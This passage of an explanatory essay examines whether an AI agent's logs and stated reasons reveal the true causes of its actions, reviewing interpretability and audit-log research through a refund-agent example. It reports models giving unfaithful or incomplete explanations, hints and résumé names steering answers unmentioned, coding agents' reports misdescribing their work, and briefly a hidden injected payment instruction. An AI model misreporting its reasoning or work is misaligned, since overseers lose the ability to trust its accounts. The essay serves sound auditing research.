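The agent could also correct the edit in later steps, and Khanzadeh reports that it often noticed the contradiction and went back to its original view. If it wrote "In fact, human emissions are the main cause" and then answered accordingly, its answer may well have depended on its written reasoning, including the correction. The correction is a backup, like Billy's rock, which breaks the bottle only if Suzy doesn't throw. Since the original run contained no correction, Halpern's definition allows us to leave the correction out while we change the first step. Project Ariadne doesn't include that test. Making the agent answer immediately after the edit would come closer to it, despite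 the problem that Bogdan and colleagues found with immediate answers.

A model probably doesn't need to suspect tampering to correct an error inserted into its reasoning. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four large open models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The models detected changes no better than chance without a warning, and only slightly better than chance when warned that someone might have changed their reasoning. A model may correct an inserted error the same way it corrects its own mistakes.

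The scores are also hard to interpret. Khanzadeh doesn't report a control that reran the agent from the same point with its original step, so we don't know how much the answers would have varied by chance. Canale and Soulis's placebo runs showed how large that variation can be. Khanzadeh's paper also describes a set of 500 questions but bases its overall violation rate of 77% on 30 audited chains of thought.

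### Allowing for backups

One way to detect a cause that has a backup is to disable the backup and test again. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, do this for steps in mathematical reasoning. They slightly change the numbers in a step and measure how much this alters the probability of the original answer. They then repeat the test with the numbers in all the earlier steps also changed, so that those steps no longer support the answer. The step's score is the average size of the two effects.

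Suppose the support agent writes that the refund is within policy, then adds the sentence about the $100 limit. The ordinary test changes only the sentence about the limit, which might leave the probability of a refund at 0.9, an effect of 0. If we also change the earlier statement, the probability might be 0.9 with the original sentence about the limit and 0.3 with the altered one, an effect of 0.6. The score is the average of the two effects, so it would be 0.3.

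Even with this allowance, many steps seem to have almost no effect. Zhao and colleagues studied eleven models with between 1.5 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters. On a standard set of maths problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% of those by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. Larger models generally had fewer such steps. When they removed the lower-scoring half of the steps, the models they tested largely kept their accuracy, which suggests that the score finds steps a model can do without.

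The method still has two limitations. It makes the model answer immediately, so a step that matters because it leads to a later calculation can appear useless. And changing the earlier text may not change what the model does if something it learned in training leads to the same result, such as GPT-4o's knowledge of the climate or the support agent's tendency to grant refunds.

*Breaking the Chain* (2026) looks at models that write a structured intermediate result, similar to a list of scored options, before they answer. The models' answers usually agreed with what they had written, but often stayed the same when the researchers edited it. Telling the models more firmly to follow the structure helped only a little, while having ordinary code work out the answer from it helped much more. Deliberation logs and selection logs differ in the same way, because the model makes the choice after writing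 a deliberation log, while code makes the choice from a selection log.

### Text that causes an action without explaining it

Edits can also make a model seem to rely on its text more than it did. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) had small models follow chains of made-up facts and write down each step. When they edited a step in the text, Qwen3-4B gave the answer the edit implied in 88.2% of cases. When they left the text alone and altered only the model's activations at that step, it gave the answer implied by the change in 76.9%. They suggest that a model may read and use an edited step even if it didn't rely on the original. Part of the gap may come from the method, because altering the activations for the underlying fact in the prompt worked only 83% of the time.

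A more serious problem is that, even if the edit measures the effect correctly, the text can cause the action and still leave out why the model wrote that text. Macar and colleagues studied this using multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They found 40 questions on which the hint made a 14-billion-parameter model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose the hinted answer. For each question, they hand-picked a chain of thought that led to that answer without mentioning the hint.

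They then removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first sentence of this reasoning, and let it continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The more of the reasoning they included, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, even though it could no longer see the hint. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". Across all the runs, the word "Wait", which often begins a correction, was 30% less common when the model had seen a hint.

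Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separate two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer given a prompt x and a chain of thought c, and let xₕ and cₕ be the versions with the hint:

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

The direct effect comes from adding the hint to the prompt while keeping the original reasoning. The indirect effect comes from using the reasoning that the hint produced, without the hint in the prompt. With a hint from a professor, all three small models tested showed an indirect effect on every set of questions, even though their reasoning apparently did not mention the hint. Results for larger models were more mixed. Llama-3.3-70B showed the effect, but with one type of hint, Qwen-3-32B's reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.

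Zaman and Srivastava argue that such reasoning may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. The distinction seems useful, but their automatic check caught only 31% of the places where a model mentioned the hint, so some of the reasoning may have mentioned it after all. Macar and colleagues' result is more convincing on this point because they did their selection by hand.

An omission like this can matter a great deal. Macar and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job applicants, changing only the name on each résumé. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in such reasoning, but the name affected which other reasons appeared, such as the applicant being overqualified. On average, differences in these reasons accounted for 77.5% of the gap in decisions between names typical of Black women and names typical of white men. This figure comes from a regression across runs,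 not from editing the text, and the link was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

The refund could happen the same way. The customer's threat might make the model look for a reason to pay, and because $80 is under $100, it writes the sentence about the limit. That sentence is true, and it is a but-for cause of the refund, because without it the model would have offered store credit. But a manager who reads it won't learn that the threat led the model to write it.

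Napa and colleagues note that the providers' interfaces don't let users supply the start of a chain of thought, so outsiders can rarely edit the reasoning of the leading commercial models. They can edit the request instead. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) did this with four commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Changing how a report framed its findings reversed between half and four-fifths of the decisions selected for the test, but only 20% to 68% of the models' explanations mentioned the change. By contrast, when the researchers raised a stated probability, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the increase in at least 92% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases.

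An auditor could test for the threat's influence in the same way, by comparing runs of the refund request with and without it.

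## Can the causes be found inside the model instead?

Comparing runs with and without the threat can show that it influenced the refund, but not how. Someone who can run the model on her own machine can inspect and change every number it computes between the customer's message and the tool call. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a structural causal model of the kind Halpern and Pearl use. The prompt sets the exogenous variables, the activations are the endogenous variables, and the network's weights supply the equations. Nobody has a fully certain causal model of a forest fire, but for a language model, the paper states, "we know the causal model with complete certainty".

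So we now have the equations, but there are billions of them, and their variables are unlabelled numbers. By Halpern's definition, the value of neuron 2046 in layer 28 might be a cause of the refund, but knowing this wouldn't help a manager decide whether to lower the limit.

### Copying and removing activations

The standard experiment is activation patching, which copies part of one run into another. The part is often an attention head, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, or an MLP layer, which processes the information at each token. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains it with an example from grammar:

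1. Run the model on "The managers" and save the output of one component.
2. Run it on "The manager" and record how strongly it prefers "is" to "are" as the next word.
3. Run it on "The manager" again, but overwrite the component's output with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the preference has moved towards "are".

In the refund case, we could run a but-for test on one part of the network. We would save a component's output on a request without the threat and copy it into the run with the threat. If the probability of a refund falls, that component carried some of the threat's influence.

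Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero, to its average over many texts, or to its value on an unrelated prompt. None of these is a neutral way to turn the component off. For example, if the values of two neurons always lie on a circle, their average is at the centre, a point they never reach.

Access to the activations also makes another test possible. McGrath and colleagues define a component's direct effect as the change in the output when we alter that component and reset all the others to their values in the original run. In Halpern's terms, those other components are the witness. If an investigator could find the rule-first agent's two approval steps in the network, they could use this technique to run the test that was impossible with replay.

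### Options the model never writes

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", units that often respond to one recognisable concept, and mapped which features influenced which others. They then tested the map by suppressing or strengthening features in the original model.

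In their best-known example, the model completed a rhyming couplet. Given the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise the line and choose a rhyme only at the end.

When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" much more often. Other words changed too, since "like a starving" no longer fit the ending. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that when the researchers suppressed the feature for the rhyme instead, the line ended in "jaguar". They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

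The finished couplet doesn't contain the word "habit", so a log based on the text would omit the model's most likely alternative. But the activations at the line break influenced the rest of the line, so at least some unwritten options remain in the network for a while, whether or not the model can report them. This partly answers Chuma and colleagues' objection that a transformer keeps no record of the options it abandons.

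The suppression experiment shows that "habit" was a backup, like Billy's rock, but not that it helped to cause "rabbit". When a scaffold takes the highest-scoring option, store credit's low score is a cause of the choice. To find out whether the weakness of "habit" was also a cause, we would have to strengthen "habit" alone and see whether it replaced "rabbit".

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?* that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters using a simpler method, steering at a single token at the end of the first line. The steering reliably changed the rhyme of the next line, and often its wording. One model had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Planning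 ahead therefore seems common even in small models. But these experiments moved models from one type of ending to another, so they are weaker evidence that a model holds several candidates at once.

Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model misdescribed its own calculation. It correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. Inside the model, one group of features estimated that the sum was near 92, and another computed that it ended in 5. But when the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens. This explanation is a retrospective log that describes a method the model didn't use. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add in a separate process.

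Their method often finds nothing. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried. The support agent could therefore have considered store credit even if a search inside it found no trace of the idea.

### When removing a cause changes nothing

Mueller argues that the same puzzles about causation arise inside the network. Suppose two components push the model towards a refund, but their combined effect levels off, so that the push is 0.95 with either one active alone and 1 with both. Removing one lowers the push by only 0.05, so an investigator who ignores effects below 0.1 would discard both components, although they are the only reasons for the refund. This case has the same structure as the agent in which the limit and the habit operate at once, but on a smaller scale.

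Removing components in pairs would reveal the effect, but a model with 1,000 attention heads has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Mueller suggests testing more varied inputs and activating a component on a prompt where it is normally inactive. If the component is sufficient by itself, activating it should produce the behaviour.

It is unclear how often this happens in language models. Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet shown it in a large one, and that the contributions of several components usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. This fits an example from Lindsey and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" using both a route through "Texas" and a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so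 the shortcut wasn't enough to preserve the original answer.

A different problem with tracing causes from one component to the next is that the first cause in a chain may not be a cause of the final effect. In an example that Mueller takes from Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking. Yet the boulder didn't cause the hiker to survive, since there would have been no danger without it. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the boulder isn't a cause either, because the hiker survives without it whatever we hold fixed.

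Something similar could happen in the support agent. Suppose a message contains a hidden instruction to send a customer's refund to a stranger. One component detects the instruction, another suppresses it, and the refund goes to the customer's card. An investigator who followed the arrows from cause to effect would conclude that the malicious instruction caused the correct payment.

Dependence does pass along a chain if the first event can put the middle one into any of its possible states and has no other route to the outcome. Mueller thinks these conditions rarely hold for individual neurons or attention heads, because so many routes bypass each one. An investigator could avoid the problem by keeping only components that affect the final output, but she would lose the steps that explain what activated those components. For instance, earlier researchers traced how a small model predicts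 "4" in a numbered list and found a feature for "the next number" that had no apparent cause. Mueller traced that feature separately and found earlier features that detect single numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing lists.

### Networks that seem to repair themselves

Backups inside networks are better documented than simultaneous causes. Researchers first noticed them in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, when it completed sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Certain attention heads supply the next word, "Juana". When the researchers disabled these heads, others that had seemed unimportant began to supply the name. These became known as backup heads.

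McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a model with 7 billion parameters that was completing factual statements. When they replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. They also found that some late MLP layers normally reduce the score of the most likely next word, and reduced it less when the support for that word was removed. In the middle of the network, the two effects together restored about 70% of what the replacement had removed.

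They then asked which component is responsible for the output, the one that acted in the normal run or the one that takes over after the ablation. They suggested that Halpern's theory might help. If the later layer is an idle backup, this is preemption, as in the rule-first agent, and by the 2015 definition, of the two layers, only the first was a cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single attention heads, several families of models and ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. They found this self-repair in many later layers, but it varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the loss. Possibly 30% of it came from a step that rescales the activations, which magnifies whatever remains after a head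 is removed. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu proposed that most of the components that seem to step in when another is removed were already working against it in the normal run. On this account, removing that component also removes their opposition to it, which looks like help. They call these opposing components counterweights.

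Two simple cases from McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference. Let the output be y = x + f, where x is one component's contribution and f is a later component's response.

- **Backup:** f is 0 in the normal run and replaces x if someone removes it.
- **Erasure:** f always equals −x, so it cancels x in the normal run and disappears along with it.

Removing x leaves y unchanged whether the later component is a backup or a counterweight. In either case, an experiment that only compares "on" with "off" will make x look unimportant and show the later component's contribution rising. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish the two by changing x gradually. A backup should stay at its resting level until x is weak enough and then switch on, while a counterweight should change in proportion to the change in x.

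They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed the signal in these neurons by a "dose" λ, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is neutral and −1 is the signal from the matching statement with the opposite answer. For each later component r, they measured its contribution E to the correct verdict and fitted a straight line:

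E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the contribution that doesn't depend on the main neurons, and γ is negative for a counterweight. If own is 0 and γ is −2, the component contributes −2 in the normal run and 0 when the signal is neutral. This would show up in an ordinary ablation as a gain of 2, although the component has only stopped subtracting 2.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the main neurons. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the method could test followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

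Another result helps explain the earlier noise. Setting a neuron to zero changes its value by different amounts on different prompts, because its normal value varies. Previous studies may therefore have unknowingly intervened more strongly on some examples than on others.

The evidence is good for this task, but the task involves only one true-or-false answer at a single token. The researchers also selected the later components because they promoted or suppressed words like "true" and "wrong". The share of counterweights could be quite different elsewhere, and there may still be some real backups. The researchers didn't repeat the experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model used in the study that named the Hydra effect.

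A component's causal role depends on whether it has a backup or a counterweight. If it has an idle backup, it counts as a cause only because the refund depends on it when we hold the backup fixed. If a counterweight cancels only part of its effect, the component is still an ordinary but-for cause, but an ablation understates its importance. The counterweight worked against the refund, so it would be wrong to list it among the reasons for paying, even though its contribution rises when we remove the main component.

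### Matching the log to the activations

An auditor wants to know about limits and options, so an explanation in terms of neurons won't be enough. Causal abstraction is a way to connect neurons to those concepts. It starts with a simple causal model in familiar terms and tests whether the network behaves as that model predicts.

Suppose that the refund log implies this account of the agent's decision:

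```
U = 1 if the amount is under $100
C = 1 if the agent rejects store credit
If U = 0:             escalate to a human
If U = 1 and C = 0:   give store credit
If U = 1 and C = 1:   refund
```

We then need a mapping that translates activations into values of U and C. For example, one direction in the activations at a certain token might stand for "store credit rejected". The account is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening and translating give the same result in either order. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as follows:

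τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network (the low level), H is the account in the log (the high level), i is an intervention on the network, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the account. "Run" computes the values of all the variables, and τ translates activations into log variables. The condition must hold for every intervention the mapping covers.

Researchers usually test this by swapping activations between runs, as in activation patching. They take the part of the activations that the mapping assigns to C, copy it from one request to another, and compare the agent's action with the prediction. If we start with our $80 refund, the account makes these predictions:

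| What we copy into the $80 request | Predicted action |
|---|---|
| C from a request that ended in store credit | Store credit |
| C from another request that ended in a refund | Refund |
| U from a request for $130 | Escalate |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network does what the account predicts. The relevant part of the activations is rarely a tidy group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation (both "same" or both "different"). Researchers couldn't match its neurons to a simple three-step procedure until they rotated the activations, which means describing the same numbers along different axes. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes a standard method for finding such a rotation, which trains only the rotation until the swaps produce the predicted outputs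 and leaves the network and the account unchanged.

If the refund log passed this test on many new requests, that would be much stronger evidence than a probe provides. Changing the information would change the action as the log implies, so the consideration the log describes would have to affect the action. The auditor would also have equations in terms she understands, and could use them to apply Halpern's definition to this particular refund.

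She would still need to check that the agent was in the state C = 1 during this run, because the model could write "store credit, rejected" while its activations indicated otherwise. The account above also doesn't explain why C was 1. If the customer's threat made the agent reject store credit, the log would pass every swap in the table even though it omitted the threat.

High accuracy also shows only that the final outputs usually match. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that the measure ignores the account's variables and the steps between them. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), even exact agreement between the two levels doesn't show where in the network each variable is. That requires separately assigning each variable to its own part of the network.

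### Too many mappings

In 2025, two groups showed that several incompatible accounts of the same network can all pass the test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as checking that at least one input is true but not both, or checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second". The researchers tested two candidate procedures, and each matched the network perfectly in several different places.

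The same problem could arise with the rule-first and habit-first agents. They respond identically to every request, and if one mapping fits the first account and another fits the second, we can't use the swaps to determine which account is right. XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, which leaves few cases where rival accounts could differ. A real agent faces far more varied requests, which might rule out more of the candidates.

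*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network that solves a task matches any procedure for solving it if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. The proof doesn't depend on the network being small. Its main assumptions are that the activations retain all the information in the input and that every layer can still lead to every possible output. A powerful enough mapping can then read the whole request from the activations, itself calculate what C ought to be, and pick activations that will produce the predicted action.

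They also showed that this happens in practice. On the sentences about who gave what to whom, complicated mappings reached 100% accuracy with language models whose weights were still random. Those models couldn't do the task, so the procedure was in the mapping, not the model. If a company claimed that its refund log matched the agent's activations perfectly, we would need to know what kind of mapping it had used.

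One reply is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of such mappings rose as the model learned the task, as we would expect if they were detecting something real. The researchers share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Simple mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task. The restriction also assumes that models store information in a simple form. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that requires a more complicated mapping, but Sutter and colleagues cite what they consider strong evidence that networks encode some concepts in more complicated ways.

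Testing the mapping on new cases is a more convincing safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a complicated mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. Geiger and colleagues likewise think we should choose mappings that help us generalise and predict. They add that an internal state represents something only if it carries the information, the system uses it, and the state can be wrong. For instance, if the model misreads $1,300 as $13, a state that represents "under $100" should take the wrong value, and the agent should then act on the mistake.

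Méloux and colleagues suggest that we may not need a unique explanation, as long as the one we have predicts the network's behaviour and lets us control it. That would be enough for a manager who wants fewer cash refunds. A customer who asks for the real reason is more entitled to a single answer, and two incompatible accounts that both predict her refund don't give her one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends matching the claim to the evidence, and holds that an ablation supports a claim about the effect of that particular ablation, but "not yet a unique localisation".

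### From one answer to a long run

These experiments concern single sentences, answers and lines of verse. A support agent may write thousands of tokens and call a dozen tools before it makes a payment. The network computes each token separately, the sampler adds randomness, and the tools return results from outside software. The complete causal graph of such a run contains thousands of copies of the network's own graph, and a mapping that locates "store credit rejected" at one token may not work at another.

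An investigator could use replay to narrow the search to one decision, then look for its causes in the activations there. This would work well if the decision to issue a refund depended on a short stretch of text. It would be less useful if the decision built up gradually, as in the "nudged reasoning" that Macar and colleagues found, because there would be no single token at which to examine the activations.

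Text becomes more important when an agent's memory is limited. Some scaffolds replace a long conversation with a summary and restart the model from it. This discards the earlier activations, so anything the agent considered before the restart can affect its later actions only through the summary, or through files and records its tools have changed. If the agent had leaned towards store credit but the summary didn't mention it, that leaning could no longer influence the refund, however clearly it had appeared in the earlier activations.

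## What must a log contain before a causal claim can rest on it?

Nobody can go back for activations that a restart discarded, or for a prompt that the scaffold never saved. The people who build the support agent therefore decide in advance which questions about the refund an investigator will be able to answer. Its log entry could serve as evidence for four claims, which need different records:

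| Claim about the entry | What someone has to record | What someone has to run |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrote this text before the refund | The model's raw output, the time, the model version, and protection against later changes | Nothing |
| These options were available | The full prompt, the tools and permissions at that moment, every option with its score, and the selection rule | Nothing |
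| The stated reason made a difference | All of the above, plus the sampling settings, the tool results and the state of outside systems such as the order database | Many reruns with the reason and many without it |
| The stated reason was the actual cause, and not an idle backup | All of the above, plus the intermediate steps that led to the payment | Reruns that hold those steps at their recorded values |

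Which options count as available depends on whether code or the model made the choice. If code did, the available options were the ones it compared. If the model did, they were all the actions its tools allowed, whether or not it wrote them down, so a deliberation log can leave some out.

Reruns also need the same model. Once the provider retires the version that issued the refund, even a complete log can't show whether the limit made a difference.

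Each claim needs more evidence than the one before, but a reason can be the actual cause of an action without having made a difference to it. The limit was the actual cause of the rule-first agent's payment, even though the agent would have paid out of habit without it.

### Checking the record against the actions

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes a format called the Agent Execution Record. At each step, the agent records what it intends, what it observed and what it concluded, along with its tool calls. At the end it gives a verdict, which has a field for rejected alternatives.

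Because the agent fills in this record itself, Vispute and Kadam add three programs that it can't switch off. One logs every request to a tool server and every reply, another logs shell commands, and the third monitors files for changes. After the run, another program scores how well these logs match the agent's account. This would catch an error they describe, in which an agent reported searching the Montreal region but had sent a request for Ashburn.

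They propose to measure how well the reported calls match the intercepted ones and to have experts rate 50 of the stated intentions, but they report no results for either. The comparison of calls also covers only actions, so it can't show whether the agent acted for the reason it gave.

The comparison would miss the error in their own example. An agent investigating a database failure rejects a network fault as the cause because "all nodes reachable", and cites its first step as the evidence. But that step only looked up a name and returned three addresses, which doesn't show that any machine was reachable. The interceptors would not flag this, since the lookup really took place. A reader can spot the problem because the entry identifies the step that supposedly ruled the option out, which our refund log does not do.

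Independent logs matter because agents' own summaries omit a lot. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with the recorded tool calls in thousands of real sessions. The reports referred to about one action in eleven. That figure is low partly because the study matched each statement to at most one action, so "updated the tests" would cover one edit even if there had been twenty. The further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done.

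They couldn't determine how often the reports were false. They had a language model check individual statements against the logs, and it accepted 66 of a sample of 99. A person who read the same logs agreed with only 29 of those 66, so they drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. A company that plans to have one model audit another's log should first have a person check a sample of the auditing model's verdicts against the log.

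*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures of how completely a log records an agent's actions. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Fidelity is the share of necessary details that the log keeps for each action it covers, averaged over those actions. Suppose the support agent looked up the order, read the policy, paid the refund and sent an email, and the log contains three of these actions. Coverage is then 3/4. If each action needs five details and the log kept five for the first logged action, three for the second and one for the third, fidelity is (1 + 0.6 + 0.2)/3, or 0.6.

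A missing detail can make a question unanswerable. If the shop requires an identity check before every refund and the log has no field for that check, more entries won't show whether the agent complied. Nian and colleagues also rank protection against tampering from weakest to strongest: no protection, logs that only allow additions, entries linked by cryptographic hashes, and signed entries. Signing a log later protects it only against changes made after the signing.

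Such records take little time to make. A program that checks each tool call before it runs, and then signs a record of it, added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. However, all the evidence comes from the researchers' own tools, and they acknowledge that they haven't audited a deployed system from start to finish. A log could also score 1 on both coverage and fidelity without containing anything about why the agent acted.

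### Testing whether a reason made a difference

More observations of the same kind don't fill that gap. In *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) start from Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question: what occurs together (association), what would happen if we changed something (intervention), and what would have happened in this case if something had been different (counterfactual). They argue that if all the evidence is about association, debate cannot narrow the answer to an intervention or counterfactual question beyond the bounds that evidence sets. Even evidence from reruns can leave wide bounds, as it did for our randomly sampled refund.

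TRACE is a format that makes such gaps visible. Each record states a claim, its type, the evidence and objections, which tests it failed, what is missing, and a verdict. If only the log entry supported the claim that the limit caused the refund, the record should classify the claim as causal, give the verdict "defer" and list the missing reruns. A language model may fill in many of these fields. Chang and Chang accept that it is unreliable, but argue that separate fields are easier to check than free text. They haven't yet tested the format in a working system, and their main example, about planning a flood rescue, is only an illustration.

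Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, did run the tests that such a claim needs. Their models performed two tasks on artificial data. In one, they chose among 13 financial advisers for a client described by 18 features, such as age and financial goals. In the other, they rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5, where each prompt contained three or four passages with different kinds of risk. The models also named the three features that had influenced them most, in order. The researchers then gave each feature two scores, based on three trials each:

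- **Necessity:** how often the decision changes when they change or remove only this feature.
- **Sufficiency:** how often the decision stays the same when they keep this feature and hide the others.

| Average result | Choosing an adviser | Rating a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between stated order and necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation between stated order and sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
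| An unnamed feature beat the weakest named one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An unnamed feature beat the weakest named one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the stated order matched the measured one perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. The stated reasons were therefore informative but unreliable. They were still much better than guesses, because a model that picked three of the 18 features at random would have a 1 in 816 chance of naming the top three. The percentages for rating prompts are lower partly because each prompt had at most four risky passages, which left few features to overlook.

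Four of the eight "models" in the averages are GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning effort. On the adviser task, it omitted a feature with higher sufficiency in 76% of its responses without reasoning, falling to 40% at the highest level. Its ranking of the features it did name showed no such steady improvement.

The scores also depend on how large a change the researchers make. When they replaced a risky passage with another of the same kind, the average necessity score was still about 0.3, so the test partly detects sensitivity to wording. They also counted a one-point change in the risk rating as a different decision.

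We could apply both tests to the refund by raising the amount to $130, then keeping it at $80 and hiding the rest of the request. This would be good evidence about whether the limit makes a difference. But the rule-first agent, the habit-first agent and the agent that uses both reasons at once would all score 0 for necessity and 1 for sufficiency on the limit. Pawar and colleagues likewise say that their scores don't show what happens inside the model.

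### Recording the steps in between

To tell those three agents apart, the log must record whether the rule or the habit approved the payment. If the scaffold applies both in code, it can record which one did, and a developer can then run the test Halpern's definition requires by removing the limit while holding the other check at its recorded result.

If the model makes the whole decision internally, a causal claim requires saved activations and a mapping from them to "rule" and "habit", and several incompatible mappings may fit equally well. A company that wants to identify the actual cause of its refunds would do better to move the decision into code.

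Without such evidence, a stated reason may be only a plausible story. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that predicting a decision, giving a rationale for it and explaining it are separate achievements that need different evidence. Accurate predictions show that a model has learned patterns in people's choices, and readers' judgements can show that a rationale is plausible, but an explanation also has to match what produced the decision. Wang writes about language models that account for human decisions, but the distinction applies equally to an agent's account of its own decisions.

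The main worry is that a system which predicts choices, combined with one that writes convincing reasons for them, could look like an explainer. Wang therefore asks anyone who claims to explain a decision to do four things:

1. Say exactly what the explanation is about, such as which information the decision-maker used.
2. Show that the evidence would have come out differently for a system that only invents plausible reasons.
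3. Use a test that suits the claim, such as changing the information in question.
4. Limit the conclusion to the tasks and populations tested.

The second requirement suggests an easy check on the refund log. We could give another model only the customer's request, the shop's policy and the fact that the agent paid $80, and ask it why the agent paid. If it also writes "the amount is under the $100 limit", the plausibility of the logged reason is no evidence that the limit influenced the agent.

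### Uses that need no causal claim

Many uses of a log don't require knowing what caused the agent's action. Vispute and Kadam compare agents' stated reasons to doctors' case notes and judges' written opinions. Hospitals and courts rely on these for audits even though they are also self-reported. The comparison is generous, because a hospital can also question the doctor, while a model that receives the transcript later may have only the transcript.

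Their argument is stronger for debugging. With thousands of structured records, engineers can measure how often an agent changes its plan after the first step, or how often experts disagree with it when it reports a confidence below 0.7. They can also check whether an agent that wrote "rule out DNS" ran a DNS test. Engineers can use these results to decide where to look for problems, even if the stated reasons didn't cause the agent's actions.

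A customer can also use a stated reason to contest a decision. Suppose the stated reason for refusing a refund is that the purchase was made "more than 30 days ago", but the customer has a receipt from last week. She can show that the reason is false without knowing whether it caused the refusal. But if something else caused it, correcting the date may not get her the money. The shop should therefore have the agent decide again with the correct date, and have a person review the case if the agent refuses on new grounds.

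A reason stated in advance can work as a commitment. If the shop announces that it pays claims under $100, another customer with an $80 claim can demand the same treatment. An auditor can also compare an agent's plan with its actions, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did.

The scaffold can also enforce the reason by reading the amount from the order database and blocking any payment over the limit. The limit then constrains what the agent can pay, whatever happens inside the model. TRACE includes a similar rule that prevents an agent from making any lasting change until a record with a verdict exists. But if the scaffold checks only that a record exists, the content of the reason matters no more than it did with the filter that approved any text containing the word "limit".

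### How readers respond to a list of options

People who find a log useful for these purposes may also trust it as an explanation. One researcher whom Suh and colleagues interviewed reported following the agent's top recommendation 80% of the time when it set out several options with reasons. This is only one person, and the recommendations may have been good, but user studies give some reason for concern.

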